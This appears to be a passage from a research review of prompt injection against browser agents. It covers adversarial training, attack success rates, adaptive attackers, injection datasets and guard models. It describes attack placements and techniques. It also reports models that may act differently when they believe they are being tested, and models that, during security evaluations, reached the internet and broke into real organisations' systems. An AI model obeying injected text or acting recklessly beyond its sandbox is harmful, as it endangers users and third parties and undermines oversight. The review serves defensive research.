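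The size of this effect differs greatly between attackers. Kimi-K3's requested text appeared on the page in 72% to 81% of runs, but the learned adversaries' exact text appeared in fewer than 0.5%. The learned adversaries' requests still had some effect, since the agents completed 41% to 54% of runs with an injection request and 73% to 76% of runs without one. The world model may have paraphrased the injections or otherwise disturbed the page. In either case, the 57.5% figure is weak evidence about resistance to any particular wording, and the Kimi-K3 result is probably the better guide.

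### Which stage improved resistance

The first stage raised completion under the learned adversaries from 48.1% to 54.3%, and adding the second stage raised it to 57.5%. Most of the gain therefore came before the agent had seen any injections. The second stage's gain of 3.1 points is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.6 to 6.9 points if all runs were independent. Hashmi and colleagues also trained each agent only once, so the interval leaves out variation between training runs.

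An agent trained only on the second stage reached 57.0% under attack, almost the same as with both stages. Without attacks, it scored 76.7%, compared with 81.3% with both stages. The first stage therefore mainly improves task skill, and the ablation gives no clear sign that it adds resistance to attacks once the agent also trains on them.

The agent with only the second stage also lost the least when attacked. Its score fell by 19.6 points, compared with 23.9 for the agent with both stages, 25.0 after the first stage alone and 26.8 before training. This suggests that training on injections teaches some resistance, which is partly obscured in the completion scores because they also depend on general skill. However, the second stage includes clean tasks, and the two versions used different amounts of compute. A better control would be an agent that goes through the second stage with the same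 number of tasks but no injections.

The second stage helped most against the oldest saved adversary, adding 5.8 points over the first stage alone. It added 2.5 points against the second adversary and 1.1 against the third. An agent that mainly learns to resist past attacks will have trouble with new ones on the live web.

### Completing the transfer test

A related experiment gives some reason for optimism. In *MirrorGuard*, Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained a model to correct an agent's unsafe reasoning before the agent acts. They trained it entirely in a text simulation of a desktop computer, which used a structured record of files and windows to keep its state consistent with earlier events. They then tested the corrector with real desktop software and screenshots. On one benchmark, the share of unsafe runs by the agent UI-TARS fell from 66.5% to 13.0%, while the corrector wrongly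 stopped 2 of 39 harmless tasks.

Safety training can therefore carry over from simulated text to real software. But *MirrorGuard* leaves the agent unchanged, and its unsafe runs involve harmful user requests as well as attacks such as deceptive pop-ups. The researchers also left out the benchmark's phishing websites and emails, partly because they could not reliably reset a live Gmail account.

The next step for AdvSim2Real would be to run all four agents from the results table on the same forms in Chromium, with and without injections. A script would insert each injection into the HTML exactly as written. Each agent would first face the same fixed set of injections, then an adaptive attacker such as Kimi-K3. The existing program detects clicks on "Reset all" and changes to protected fields, so injections designed to cause these actions would give a true attack success rate.

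The test would need roughly 4,000 runs per agent, preferably on many more than 150 forms, to reliably detect a difference of 3 points, about what the second stage added in the simulator. Cost should not be the main obstacle, since the model calls for the whole Kimi-K3 evaluation cost less than $40.

Even a good result would apply only to the study's own forms. To test agents on public websites, researchers could choose live sites at random, as in the Fara1.5 test, and use a proxy, as in *WAREX*, to add the injections on their own machines. The agents would see real scripts, clutter and layouts. If an agent resisted injections on the forms but obeyed them on these sites, that would show a realism gap that cannot be measured in the simulator.

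## Agents trained in browsers and by AI companies

AdvSim2Real's gain in task skill carried over to a real browser, but Hashmi and colleagues did not attack their agents there. In *Dual-Modality Multi-Stage Adversarial Safety Training*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) used their method, DMAST, to train an agent against injections in a running browser, then attacked it on websites it had not trained on. This tested whether the agent's own resistance carried over from one set of sites to another. Anthropic also trains its agents against injections and publishes attack success rates for browser use. Neither Liu, Li and colleagues nor Anthropic measured resistance on public websites.

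### One change to the page, two views of it

Many web agents receive a screenshot and an accessibility tree of the same page. A researcher who plants an injection in only one of them creates a page that could hardly exist, such as one with a dialog that appears in the screenshot but not in the tree. DMAST avoids this by changing the page itself. The attacker, a language model, writes a fragment of HTML, such as a false error notice with a box for an email address, and chooses where to put it. A script inserts the fragment and the browser redraws the page, so the screenshot and the tree contain the same attack. The agent can also click the fragment's buttons and type in its boxes.

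The script marks each fragment with a "data-attacker" attribute so it can remove the fragment before the next step. The attribute doesn't appear in screenshots, and accessibility trees normally omit it, so the agent can't use it as a shortcut. But a guard trained on the raw HTML of these pages could find every attack by looking for the attribute.

Liu and colleagues first measured how attack success depends on whether the injection appears in the page's accessibility tree, its screenshot, or both. Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google, attempted each of 125 MiniWoB++ tasks eight times per condition. Its prompt included invented private data, such as a password, and an attack succeeded if that data appeared in one of the agent's actions. Attacks succeeded 24.1% of the time when they were only in the accessibility tree, 34.4% when they were only in the screenshot, and 35.7% when they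 were in both. The last two rates are too close to show a real difference. Testing with injections only in the accessibility tree would have understated the attack success rate for this model by about a third.

### How DMAST trains an agent

The trained model is the smaller Gemma-3-12B. It plays both the agent and the attacker, with different instructions for each role. Training has three stages:

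1. The model imitates successful runs by Gemma-3-27B in both roles. The agent's runs include some without attacks, so that it doesn't become too cautious.
2. The researchers take clean runs by the larger model and add an attack to each page, but keep the original action as the correct answer. A model that sees both versions of the page writes reasoning for that action, based only on the task and without mentioning the attack. The smaller model learns to reproduce the reasoning and the action.
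3. The agent and the attacker train against each other by reinforcement learning for ten rounds, in runs of up to five steps.

In the last stage of DMAST, the agent receives +1 if it completes the task without revealing private data, and −1 otherwise. Failing the task without leaking data therefore scores the same as leaking it, whereas AdvSim2Real gives 0 to a failure in which the agent doesn't take the attacker's target action. The DMAST attacker is rewarded only when the data leaks, so it earns no reward for just making the page unusable.

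The second stage also teaches the agent to continue its task without mentioning the attack, but a user whose account page contains a fake password request would probably want to know about it.

### From MiniWoB++ to unfamiliar sites

The researchers trained the agent on MiniWoB++ tasks, keeping 28 for testing. They also tested it on 100 tasks from VisualWebArena, a set of self-hosted websites with tasks that depend partly on images. These sites are much more like ordinary websites than MiniWoB++'s small exercises, but they are still replicas. The table shows results under attack, where a task counts as completed only if no private data leaked.

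| Agent | MiniWoB++, attack success | MiniWoB++, completed | VisualWebArena, attack success | VisualWebArena, completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.9% | 14.0% | 41.2% | 6.2% |
| Security prompt only | 7.4% | 15.3% | 8.2% | 3.1% |
| Reinforcement learning against fixed attacks | 14.6% | 21.8% | 30.9% | 8.2% |
| DMAST | 10.8% | 25.7% | 21.4% | 10.2% |
| DMAST and security prompt | 4.5% | 25.0% | 7.2% | 8.2% |

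DMAST cut the attack success rate by 43% on the held-out MiniWoB++ tasks and by 48% on VisualWebArena, so the relative reduction was no smaller on unfamiliar sites. The drop of 19.8 percentage points on VisualWebArena has a 95% confidence interval of about 7 to 32 points, so the benefit is probably real but its size is uncertain. The change in task completion is even less certain, because the agent completed 6 tasks before training and 10 after.

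The trained agent's attack success rate is 10.6 points higher on VisualWebArena than on MiniWoB++, and the untrained agent's is 22.3 points higher. Most or all of the trained agent's increase could therefore come from harder tasks or more effective attacks on VisualWebArena, rather than from resistance that failed to carry over. A developer who measured only the trained agent could mistake the whole increase for a realism gap.

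Reinforcement learning accounts for most of the improvement on VisualWebArena. Attack success was 36.4% after the first stage, 36.7% after the second and 21.4% after the third, which used reinforcement learning. This fits Hashmi and colleagues' objection to training on fixed examples, although the third stage also gave the agent more training. DMAST's 9.5-point lead over reinforcement learning against fixed attacks could be due to chance.

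With a security prompt alone, the attack success rate on VisualWebArena was 8.2%, lower than with any of the training methods. Liu and colleagues object that the prompt makes the agent too cautious to act, because task completion fell to 3.1%. But that drop was from 6 tasks to 3, and completion did not fall on MiniWoB++. When they added the prompt to the trained agent, attacks succeeded on 7 tasks, compared with 8 for the prompt alone. Training therefore had little measurable effect on attack success on VisualWebArena once the agent had the prompt, though it may have helped the agent complete more tasks.

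The attacks were also more familiar to the agent than the sites were. Gemma-3-27B wrote attacks for the first two stages of training and also wrote those in the final tests. Of the three parts of the realism gap, the experiment changed the page but kept the same source of injections. All the attacks sought private data, so the results don't show whether the agent would refuse injected instructions to post a comment or change a contact address.

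### Related training methods

DMAST builds on ARLAS, a 2025 system from a team led by Zizhao Wang that shares members with DMAST's. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) describes ARLAS as population-based adversarial reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, the agent faces a collection of attackers instead of only the latest one, so it is less likely to forget old defenses as it learns new ones. DMAST's leak test comes from ARLAS, including the invented private data and automatic text matching.

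*ToolHazard* (2026) separates training and test environments more strictly, with 60 for training and 28 different ones for testing, but these consist of software tools, not websites. It combined 300 tasks with six kinds of attack, then removed broken cases and attacks that an agent would never see while doing the task, which left 1,040 of the 1,800 candidates. Tests on web pages need a similar filter. *ToolHazard* also scores task completion and obedience to the attacker separately, so its reward can distinguish failing a task without obeying the attacker from a successful attack.

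### What Anthropic discloses

In November 2025, Anthropic said it uses reinforcement learning to reward Claude for identifying and refusing malicious instructions in simulated web content, even when they appear urgent or authoritative. DMAST's agent, by contrast, learns not to mention the attack. Anthropic also reported an attack success rate of 1.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 in its browser extension.

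That figure includes the effect of classifiers and other safeguards around the model. Without them the rate was 8.0%, which better reflects what the model itself had learned. The attacker combined known techniques and had 100 attempts at each environment. Each published rate is based on roughly 2,200 to 3,200 attacks, so there were probably only a few dozen environments.

The most detailed recent figures are in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September. The browser test has 110 environments that the models never saw in training. Professional red-teamers (people hired to test a system by attacking it) wrote the attacks. Anthropic chose environments where the agent always encounters the attack, and each environment has a program that checks whether the attack worked. Each model faced ten attempts per environment. "Auto mode" is a set of safeguards that inspects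 what the agent reads and blocks dangerous actions.

| Model | Attempts that succeeded, no safeguards | Environments with at least one success | Attempts that succeeded, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.04% | 18 of 110 | 0.09% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.09% | 7 of 110 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.28% | 2 of 110 | 0% |

Of the 29 successful attacks on Fable 5.1, 21 came from attempts in which a classifier handed the session to an older Claude model. The classifier does this when it suspects a risk related to cybersecurity or biology, which happened in about 16% of attempts. In the remaining attempts, the attack success rate was about 0.9%. A user who selects Fable 5.1 may therefore unexpectedly get an older model that resists attacks less well.

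The red-teamers developed these attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic reused them unchanged on the newer models. The newer models therefore probably look safer than they would against attacks developed against them. Anthropic makes a similar point about a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, where models tend to do worse on attacks that people wrote specifically for them.

Changes in the test also make it hard to track progress from one model to the next. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reports a hijack rate of 31% before safeguards for Claude Opus 4.8 on 129 web environments held out from training. This is nearly four times the rate for Opus 4.5, but the attackers were professional red-teamers instead of an automated system, so Opus 4.8 was not necessarily less resistant. The Decoder, another news site, reports a 0% success rate for attacks on Claude Opus 5 across 129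 browser scenarios. In the September test, the rate for the same model was 2.09% without safeguards.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released later that month, reports that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every injection test. It adds that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions, at least in some circumstances.

These figures do not show how much the simulated training pages contributed. Anthropic compares different models, with and without safeguards, but not the same model with and without injection training. It does not explain how the pages in the September test were made or how much they resemble the training pages. An environment can be new to a model and still come from the same generator as its training pages, as with BrowseSafe's held-out websites. Anthropic also does not report task completion in the browser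 results, so they do not show how many harmless tasks auto mode interrupts.

Habits learned in artificial environments can spread to other environments. Anthropic found that some computer-use environments had accidentally rewarded the model for guessing login details, and related cheating then appeared in environments held out from training. Anthropic removed the faulty environments from future training. Resistance to injection might not spread as easily as this unwanted habit did, but the finding shows why developers need to check what their synthetic pages reward.

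### Other companies and live tests

OpenAI keeps retraining its Atlas browser agent against new attacks, but *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* quotes the company as calling prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully solved". Liu and colleagues based the fixed-attack training in their comparison partly on Google's published work on defending Gemini. Perplexity's BrowseSafe results are for a guard rather than an agent.

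Gray Swan's benchmark compares models from several companies, but it covers coding, tool use and controlling computers through a graphical interface, not web browsing specifically. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another company. For most of the others, the rate was between 24% and 53%. The Claude models ran without safeguards specific to injections, while the others ran on their public services, which may have had such safeguards.

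None of these figures measures ASR(L), the attack success rate on live websites. Another Anthropic system card lists a "live bug bounty" in its contents, a programme that pays people to find successful attacks, but "live" could just mean that people attack the model in real time, possibly in a test environment.

### How many attempts a live test needs

Suppose researchers run an agent on public websites, add injections on their own machines and see no attack succeed. If the true attack success rate is p, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still consistent with this result at 95% confidence is given by

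(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With no success in 300 attempts, the researchers can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, they would need 3,000 attempts. A single success in 300 would raise it to about 1.6%.

Fable 5.1 with auto mode had no successful attacks in 1,100 attempts, which by this rule would put the rate below 0.27%. But the ten attempts in each environment are not independent. Without safeguards, 2.64% of attempts succeeded. If those successes had been spread at random, about 26 environments would have had at least one, but only 10 did, so a few environments were much easier to attack than the rest.

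A standard correction for such clustering is

effective attempts = n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

where m is the number of attempts per environment and ρ measures how similar their outcomes are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). A ρ of about 0.4 roughly reproduces the clustering in Fable 5.1's results. The 1,100 attempts then count as about 240, and the limit rises from 0.27% to about 1.3%. This assumes that outcomes cluster in the same way when auto mode is on.

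A live test would therefore need 300 different websites with different tasks and injections. Three hundred attempts on one forum would mostly show how the agent behaves there. With the same amount of clustering, ten attempts on each of about 140 sites would provide evidence similar to one attempt on each of 300 sites. In either case, the limit applies only to the mix of sites and attacks sampled.

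### Why an adaptive attacker changes the calculation

An adaptive attacker violates the independence assumption in a different way, by using each failure to choose the next attempt. The rule of three assumes that every attempt is drawn from the same fixed distribution, so it does not account for attempts that improve over time. If 299 attempts fail, the 300th may be more likely to succeed than any of them. Once an attack works, the attacker can also reuse it on other people's agents.

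For its coding tests, Gray Swan trained a new version of its automated attacker for longer and on more varied attacks. On the same 40 scenarios, the success rate against Opus 5 without safeguards rose from 2.68% to 90.93% of attempts. Anthropic regards this as a stress test because the attacker had trained on those scenarios, which a real attacker usually can't do. Still, the scenarios and the model stayed the same, so the earlier low rate mostly reflected a weaker attacker.

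Repeated attempts can also succeed less often than they would if each attempt were independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates on Gray Swan's benchmark of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. Independent attempts would have given about 38% after ten and 99% after 100. Attacks probably succeeded quickly in some scenarios and almost never in others. Even an undisputed single-attempt success rate is therefore a poor predictor of what a persistent attacker can do.

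Researchers can still apply the rule of three to an adaptive attacker by counting each whole campaign as one trial. They could give the attacker 100 attempts on each of 300 independently chosen sites, resetting it before each new site. If every campaign failed, they could be 95% confident that such a campaign succeeds on fewer than about 1% of similar sites. The result would apply only to that attacker with that number of attempts, and the test would take up to 30,000 runs.

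### Whether agents behave differently in a test

All these calculations assume that an agent behaves the same way in a test as in use, but a model that recognises an artificial page might behave differently. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may be aware of being evaluated more often than the company believes.

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had reached the internet during security tests and broken into the systems of three organisations. In a September assessment of four such incidents, Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. A model's belief that it is in a test can therefore persist in real surroundings and may make it less careful. But the models were carrying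 out assigned hacking tasks, not following instructions that a stranger had planted in a web page, so the incidents do not show whether agents resist injections better or worse on synthetic pages.

Tests on synthetic pages could understate or overstate the danger of prompt injection. An agent might learn in training that pages with invented brands and oddly tidy data often contain injections, and become more suspicious when it sees them. Attacks would then succeed less often in tests than on a real shop. Alternatively, the agent might give away an obviously invented password because it assumes that nobody can be harmed, but guard a real one more carefully, in which case tests would overstate the danger.

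Researchers could check this by giving an agent several versions of the same page, task and injection that differ only in signs of artificiality, such as the web address, the brand names and the user's details. They should include versions without an injection, because an agent that became suspicious of every realistic page would also fail more ordinary tasks. The agent's stated reasoning could help explain a difference but would not be enough on its own, since a model can respond to such signs without mentioning them.

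## Injections collected from live websites

Nearly all the attacks in the earlier tests came from researchers, their models or hired red-teamers. BrowseSafe++ (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) mostly uses injections from pages that a deployed browser agent read for its users. Of its 38,675 pairs of pages, 32,187 use injections from pages the agent read between September 2025 and September 2026. The other 6,488 use synthetic injections kept from BrowseSafe. The dataset is the best available evidence of what agents encounter in use, although the text around each injection is no longer the original.

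### From a million pages to 32,187

The researchers kept all of the roughly 603,000 pages that the agent's existing injection classifier had flagged. They also added as many as 3,000 pages a day that matched one of 25 text patterns. After they removed duplicates, 1,092,957 pages remained.

GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash then each judged twice whether a page contained an instruction meant to divert an agent from its task. A page needed four of the six votes to pass, so at least two models had to agree. Of the pages judged, 58,036 (5.3%) passed. Even if the classifier had flagged all of them, at most about 11% of its flags would have passed the vote.

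To protect privacy, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced names, brands and addresses with invented ones and rewrote each page's prose, but kept the layout. Claude Sonnet 5 checked the result, and people reviewed about a tenth of the pages. The researchers inserted the injection verbatim into the rewritten page to make the attacked version, and kept a copy without it as the control. They prepared both versions as HTML, Markdown, an accessibility tree and a screenshot, and required the injection to appear in all four formats of the attacked version. If it was missing from any, they moved it elsewhere on the page, and after three failed attempts they dropped the pair.

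| Pages remaining after each step | Observed injections | Synthetic injections |
|---|---|---|
| Vote | 58,036 | 7,297 |
| Rewriting | 48,092 | 6,854 |
| Check of all four views | 33,561 | 6,503 |
| Final review | 32,187 | 6,488 |

The check of the four views removed 30% of the observed injections that reached it but only 5% of the synthetic ones, probably because many real injections are in markup that never appears in a screenshot. BrowseSafe++ therefore probably under-represents injections of this kind. The researchers do not report how many injections they moved.

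The vote also narrows the dataset by excluding any injection that only one of the three models recognised. An injection that the agent's own classifier missed could enter only by matching a text pattern. The dataset is therefore least likely to include the most deceptive attacks on the web.

### How observed injections differ from synthetic ones

The observed injections come from the kinds of page that people ask agents to read, which BrowseSafe's templates did not reproduce well.

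| Type of website | Observed | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| News and blogs | 36% | 5% |
| Shared documents | 17% | 20% |
| Forums | 15% | 6% |
| Web apps | 7% | 12% |
| Video sites | 7% | 26% |
| Email | 2% | 11% |
| Checkout pages | 0.2% | 1.8% |

Only 69 observed injections were on checkout pages, so the dataset says little about purchases, where an attack could cost the user money directly.

The published counts for wording, aim and type combine the two sources, so they give only upper or lower limits for the observed injections. Across both sources, only 1,580 injections use indirect or "stealth" wording, so at least 95% of the observed ones are explicit. This is partly because the vote favours attacks that are easy to recognise. At most 21% of the observed injections try to extract data, whereas nearly all of BrowseSafe's did. The most common aims across both sources are unauthorised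 actions (43%) and disruption of the task (34%).

Chen, Zhang and colleagues had to extend BrowseSafe's list of attack types from 11 to 24. The additions include fake policy updates, fake verification requests and attempts to override the user's preferences, all of which they often saw on live pages. Role manipulation and multi-step chains are the two most common types and together make up more than a third of the observed injections.

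Most injections are in ordinary text: 29% in paragraphs, 26% in content posted by users, 22% in shared documents and 9% in messages. Hidden markup accounts for about 8%, compared with 43% on BrowseSafe's test pages. These placement labels are hard to interpret because the dataset lists 246 injections in HTML comments, which a screenshot cannot show, even though every injection had to appear in the screenshot. The labels may record where an injection was found rather than where it ended up.

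In 24.4% of pairs, the injection and the page around it have no language in common, usually because the injection is in English and the page is not. For example, 840 pages contain Japanese text, but only 85 injections do. A guard could learn to treat a sudden change of language as a sign of an injection. That cue is valid on these pages, but it would fail against an attacker who translated the injection, and it might cause false alarms on the many non-English sites that include some English.

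### Training on matched pairs

Chen, Zhang and colleagues used the pairs to train BrowseSafe-Guard, which consists of two small guard models, one for text and one for screenshots. For each pair, training pushes the score of the attacked page up and the score of the clean copy down. It also adds a penalty when the two scores are too close together:

loss = ½ × [BCE(f(x⁺), 1) + BCE(f(x⁻), 0)] + λ × ln(1 + exp(m − f(x⁺) + f(x⁻)))

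Here f is the guard's score, x⁺ is the attacked page and x⁻ is its clean copy. BCE (binary cross-entropy) is the usual penalty for a wrong classification, where 1 means attacked and 0 means clean. The margin m is the target difference between the two scores, and λ is the weight of the comparison. For the text guard, m is 0.5 and λ is 0.75.

Suppose the page is a blog post about chatbots, and the guard gives the attacked version a score of 2 and the clean one 1.5. Both scores are high because the topic looks suspicious. The classification part of the loss is 0.91 and the comparison part is 0.52, for a total of 1.43. If the clean copy's score falls to −2, the total drops to 0.15. The topic raises both scores equally, so only something that appears on one page and not the other can widen the difference between them.

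Haiku rewrote every string of eight or more words on the page, but the injection kept its original wording. The guard could therefore find the injection by looking for the one passage that Haiku did not write, or for a real company's name among invented ones. Pairing does not remove these cues, and neither would help on a live page, where the surrounding text is also original.

The guard's results are consistent with this worry but don't prove it. Its F1 is 98.3 on HTML but about 93 on Markdown and accessibility trees, while GPT-6 Astra's stays between 91.3 and 91.6 in all three formats. Something in the HTML helps the trained guard much more than it helps a general model. Traces of how the researchers inserted the injection are one possible explanation. They could check by adding an original, harmless sentence to each clean copy, much as WARD's developers put harmless text in the same kind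 of box as each attack.

### Detection in each page view

The table compares the text guard with some of the 16 general models and detectors on 9,175 test pairs. "Flagged" is the false-positive rate on the clean copies.

| Model | HTML, F1 | HTML, flagged | Markdown, F1 | Markdown, flagged | Accessibility tree, F1 | Accessibility tree, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98.3 | 1.4% | 93.3 | 7.4% | 93.0 | 5.8% |
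| GPT-6 Astra | 91.6 | 14.3% | 91.3 | 15.1% | 91.6 | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.3 | 21.0% | 89.0 | 21.2% | 89.7 | 19.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.2 | 25.3% | 89.5 | 21.0% | 87.4 | 27.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.5 | 4.0% | 84.9 | 3.8% | 84.4 | 4.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.9 | 66.9% | 71.8 | 68.7% | 72.6 | 71.1% |

False alarms are the main weakness of most of the frontier models. GPT-6 Astra caught about 96% of the attacks in every view, and GPT-5.5 about 97%. But GPT-5.5 was one of the three models that voted on which injections to include, so its recall partly reflects that selection. Opus 5.5, by contrast, raised few false alarms but caught only 77% to 80% of the attacks.

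BrowseSafe-Guard has the best F1 throughout and costs about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with $19 to $181 for the frontier models. It was trained on 29,500 pairs from the same pipeline. When its threshold is set to limit false alarms, it flags under 1% of clean Markdown pages but catches only about 84% of the attacks in that format. On screenshots, the image guard scores 93.3, compared with 78.7 for the best of four general models.

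Haiku 4.5 is the only general model whose results can be compared across BrowseSafe and BrowseSafe++. On BrowseSafe's templated HTML, it caught 87% of attacks and flagged 27% of harmless pages. On BrowseSafe++, it caught about 98% of attacks but flagged 67% of harmless pages. The more realistic pages thus brought many more false alarms rather than more missed attacks. The two tests used different settings, though, so this comparison is only a rough measure of the realism gap.

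The clean copies are also harder to classify than ordinary pages, because each comes from a page that a classifier or text pattern had picked out, and many may discuss AI or contain other instructions. GPT-6 Astra would therefore probably flag fewer than 14% of the pages an average user visits in a day. Flag rates also depend on the prompt. Every clean copy had to be judged harmless, apparently by Sonnet 5, before entering the dataset, yet Sonnet 5 flagged 21% to 28% of them when given the detection prompt.

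The view of a page that a model receives affects which attacks it misses. In Markdown, recall fell by 14 to 16 points for role manipulation, preference overrides and false offers of tools, but by only 4 points for plain orders to ignore previous instructions. OpenAI's small open model GPT-OSS caught at most 74% of attacks in any single view, but it caught 88% in at least one of the three views. Checking several views would therefore catch more attacks, but it would also combine the false alarms from each view.

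### Following an injection that the model can detect

Chen, Zhang and colleagues also had 15 of the models carry out the user's task on each attacked page, separately from the detection test. The models followed the injection in 11,035 cases. In 74% of these, the same model had flagged the page when asked to look for attacks.

That is close to the models' average recall in Markdown, which works out at about 78%. A model was therefore almost as likely to have flagged the injections it followed as any others. Being able to recognise an attack seems to give little protection during a task, perhaps partly because nobody asked the models to look for attacks while they worked.

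Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 19.7% of pages, compared with 15.8% for Opus 5.5, 2.0% for GPT-5.5 and 1.6% for GPT-6 Astra. The measure was loose, like the one in WASP, because the judge counted any movement towards the injected instruction, including a change of tone or format. The agents were also told to finish everything without pausing for confirmation, which may have encouraged them to comply.

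### Injections as found and after revision

The rate is much lower under the strict measure, which counts an attack as successful only if it achieves its whole goal. The researchers gave seven agents 1,024 tasks in a sandbox. They first tried each injection as found in the dataset. If it failed, an automated adaptive attacker revised it, up to a total of 64 attempts per task.

| Agent | As found | After revision | After revision, attacker wants a changed answer | After revision, attacker wants a change to files, messages or settings |
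|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 40.6% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 81.4% | 28.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 78.8% | 86.0% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 96.9% | 83.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.0% | 93.6% | 98.0% | 82.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.9% | 95.0% | 96.9% | 90.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95.4% | 97.0% | 91.4% |

Testing with unmodified injections would rank these agents' resistance inaccurately. GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2 look about equally safe, with five and six successful attacks in 1,024 tasks, but after the injections are revised, attacks succeed 65% of the time against GPT-5.5 and 95% against Kimi K2. Sonnet 5 looks about four times as vulnerable as GPT-5.5 before revision but is the most resistant agent afterward.

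The same problem would affect a live test. If researchers tried 300 of these injections on GPT-5.5, there would be about a 23% chance that none succeeded. If none did, the rule of three would put the attack success rate below 1%. That limit would apply to the injections now on the web, but it would be almost no help in predicting the success of an attacker who keeps trying.

The realism gap can therefore also be negative. If attacks written for training are stronger than most of those on live pages, ASR(L) may be lower than ASR(S), even for an agent that would fail against a determined attacker. Realistic injections are not necessarily difficult, so a developer needs to test with both realistic and difficult ones.

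The revised rates overstate the danger in some ways. The attacker could see how the agent responded, while someone who posts a comment on a forum rarely can, although they can practise on their own copy of the same product. The agents also ran without the safeguards that companies put around their models.

Adding BrowseSafe-Guard to one agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, produced similar results. The guard blocked 94.5% of the pages with the original injections and cut the injections' success rate by about two thirds, from 4.0% to 1.4%. After 64 attempts, it reduced the share of tasks on which attacks succeeded by only a tenth, from 93.6% to 84.2%. In 182 of the 194 successful attacks that changed files, messages or settings, the guarded agent also completed the user's task, so the user might not have noticed anything wrong.

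### Splitting the results by source and date

BrowseSafe++ has synthetic and observed injections on pages that went through the same rewriting, so comparing a guard's recall on each kind would show how much of the realism gap comes from the injections. Chen, Zhang and colleagues do not report this comparison. If the synthetic pairs are spread evenly, the test set contains about 1,500 of them, enough to measure recall to within about one percentage point. The comparison would need to adjust for the different mix of websites. Training a guard only on synthetic injections and testing it on observed ones would be a stronger test.

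The researchers date every observed injection and show that the mix changes over time. Role manipulation rose from 21% of distinct injections in the last quarter of 2025 to 35% in the third quarter of 2026. The researchers don't report whether a guard trained on earlier injections catches later ones.

They also argue that attacks are becoming more varied, because 133 new combinations of type, placement and goal appeared during 2026. This evidence is weaker, because a growing sample would keep revealing rare combinations even if the web stayed the same. New combinations per 1,000 injections fell from about 21 in late 2025 to 5 in the third quarter of 2026.

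Finally, the pages are static. In the sandbox, the agent reads a page and then acts through separate tools for mail, files and messages. The dataset therefore shows little about attacks that lead an agent through several pages of a site, as in the camping-stove example.

### Surveys of public pages

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari and colleagues (2026) scanned 1.2 billion addresses from Common Crawl for 3,963 phrases typical of injections and checked the matches, partly by hand. They confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about one in 124,000. At that rate, a guard with the 90% recall and 1% false-positive rate assumed earlier would raise about 7 true alarms for every 10,000 false ones. The true rate is higher, because the search missed unusual wording, most other languages and text inside images.

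Most of these injections are very different from the comment in the camping-stove example. Site operators placed 81% of them. Users' comments or posts accounted for only 1.8%, though this share may be low because Common Crawl lacks much of social media. Khodayari and colleagues then added results from two search engines for internet servers, which brought the total to 15,387 injections. Of these, 87% were invisible to human readers, and about half were in HTTP headers, which servers send with a page but many agents never see. Many were instructions to output random numbers or not to reuse the content, and only 13 were attempts to extract data.

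The survey also casts some doubt on BrowseSafe-Guard's scores, because 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections it found. BrowseSafe++ has about 30,000 distinct injections, but two that differ by a single word count as distinct. Chen, Zhang and colleagues describe no step to keep near-copies of training injections out of the test set, so the guard may have been trained on near-copies of many test attacks.

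Google scanned Common Crawl for prompt injections. Most of the first matches were harmless text about prompt injection, such as research papers and security articles. The actual injections were mostly pranks, attempts to promote a business and notices meant to keep AI agents away. Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no absolute numbers, so the number of additional injections could be small.

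Intent is hard for a model to judge. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) examined hidden text in 142.7 million issues, comments and other items on GitHub. Among the items that reached manual review, a language model had labelled 1,019 as attacks, but the researchers confirmed only 32 of those. They also found 11 attacks that the model had labelled as something else. Many of the false positives were instructions that projects had written for their own agents.

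This matters for BrowseSafe++ because all the votes came from models, and people reviewed only a sample of the rewritten pages. A blog's list of prompts for readers to copy into a chatbot, or a team's instructions to its own assistant in a shared document, could plausibly be mistaken for role manipulation. The GitHub error rate doesn't apply directly, since Nakibly and Babo used a stricter definition that required a victim. But some of the 32,187 observed injections are probably not attacks, which would also help explain why so few of them worked as found.

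In the surveys, injections copied from the web seldom worked. When Khodayari and colleagues had 13 models summarise pages containing 100 of these injections, the models obeyed in 3.9% of runs with plain text and 1.1% with HTML. Some of the HTML runs failed because the page was too long for the model, so these results make HTML look safer than it is. Nakibly and Babo replayed their 43 attacks against five models, and one small model carried out 19% of them.

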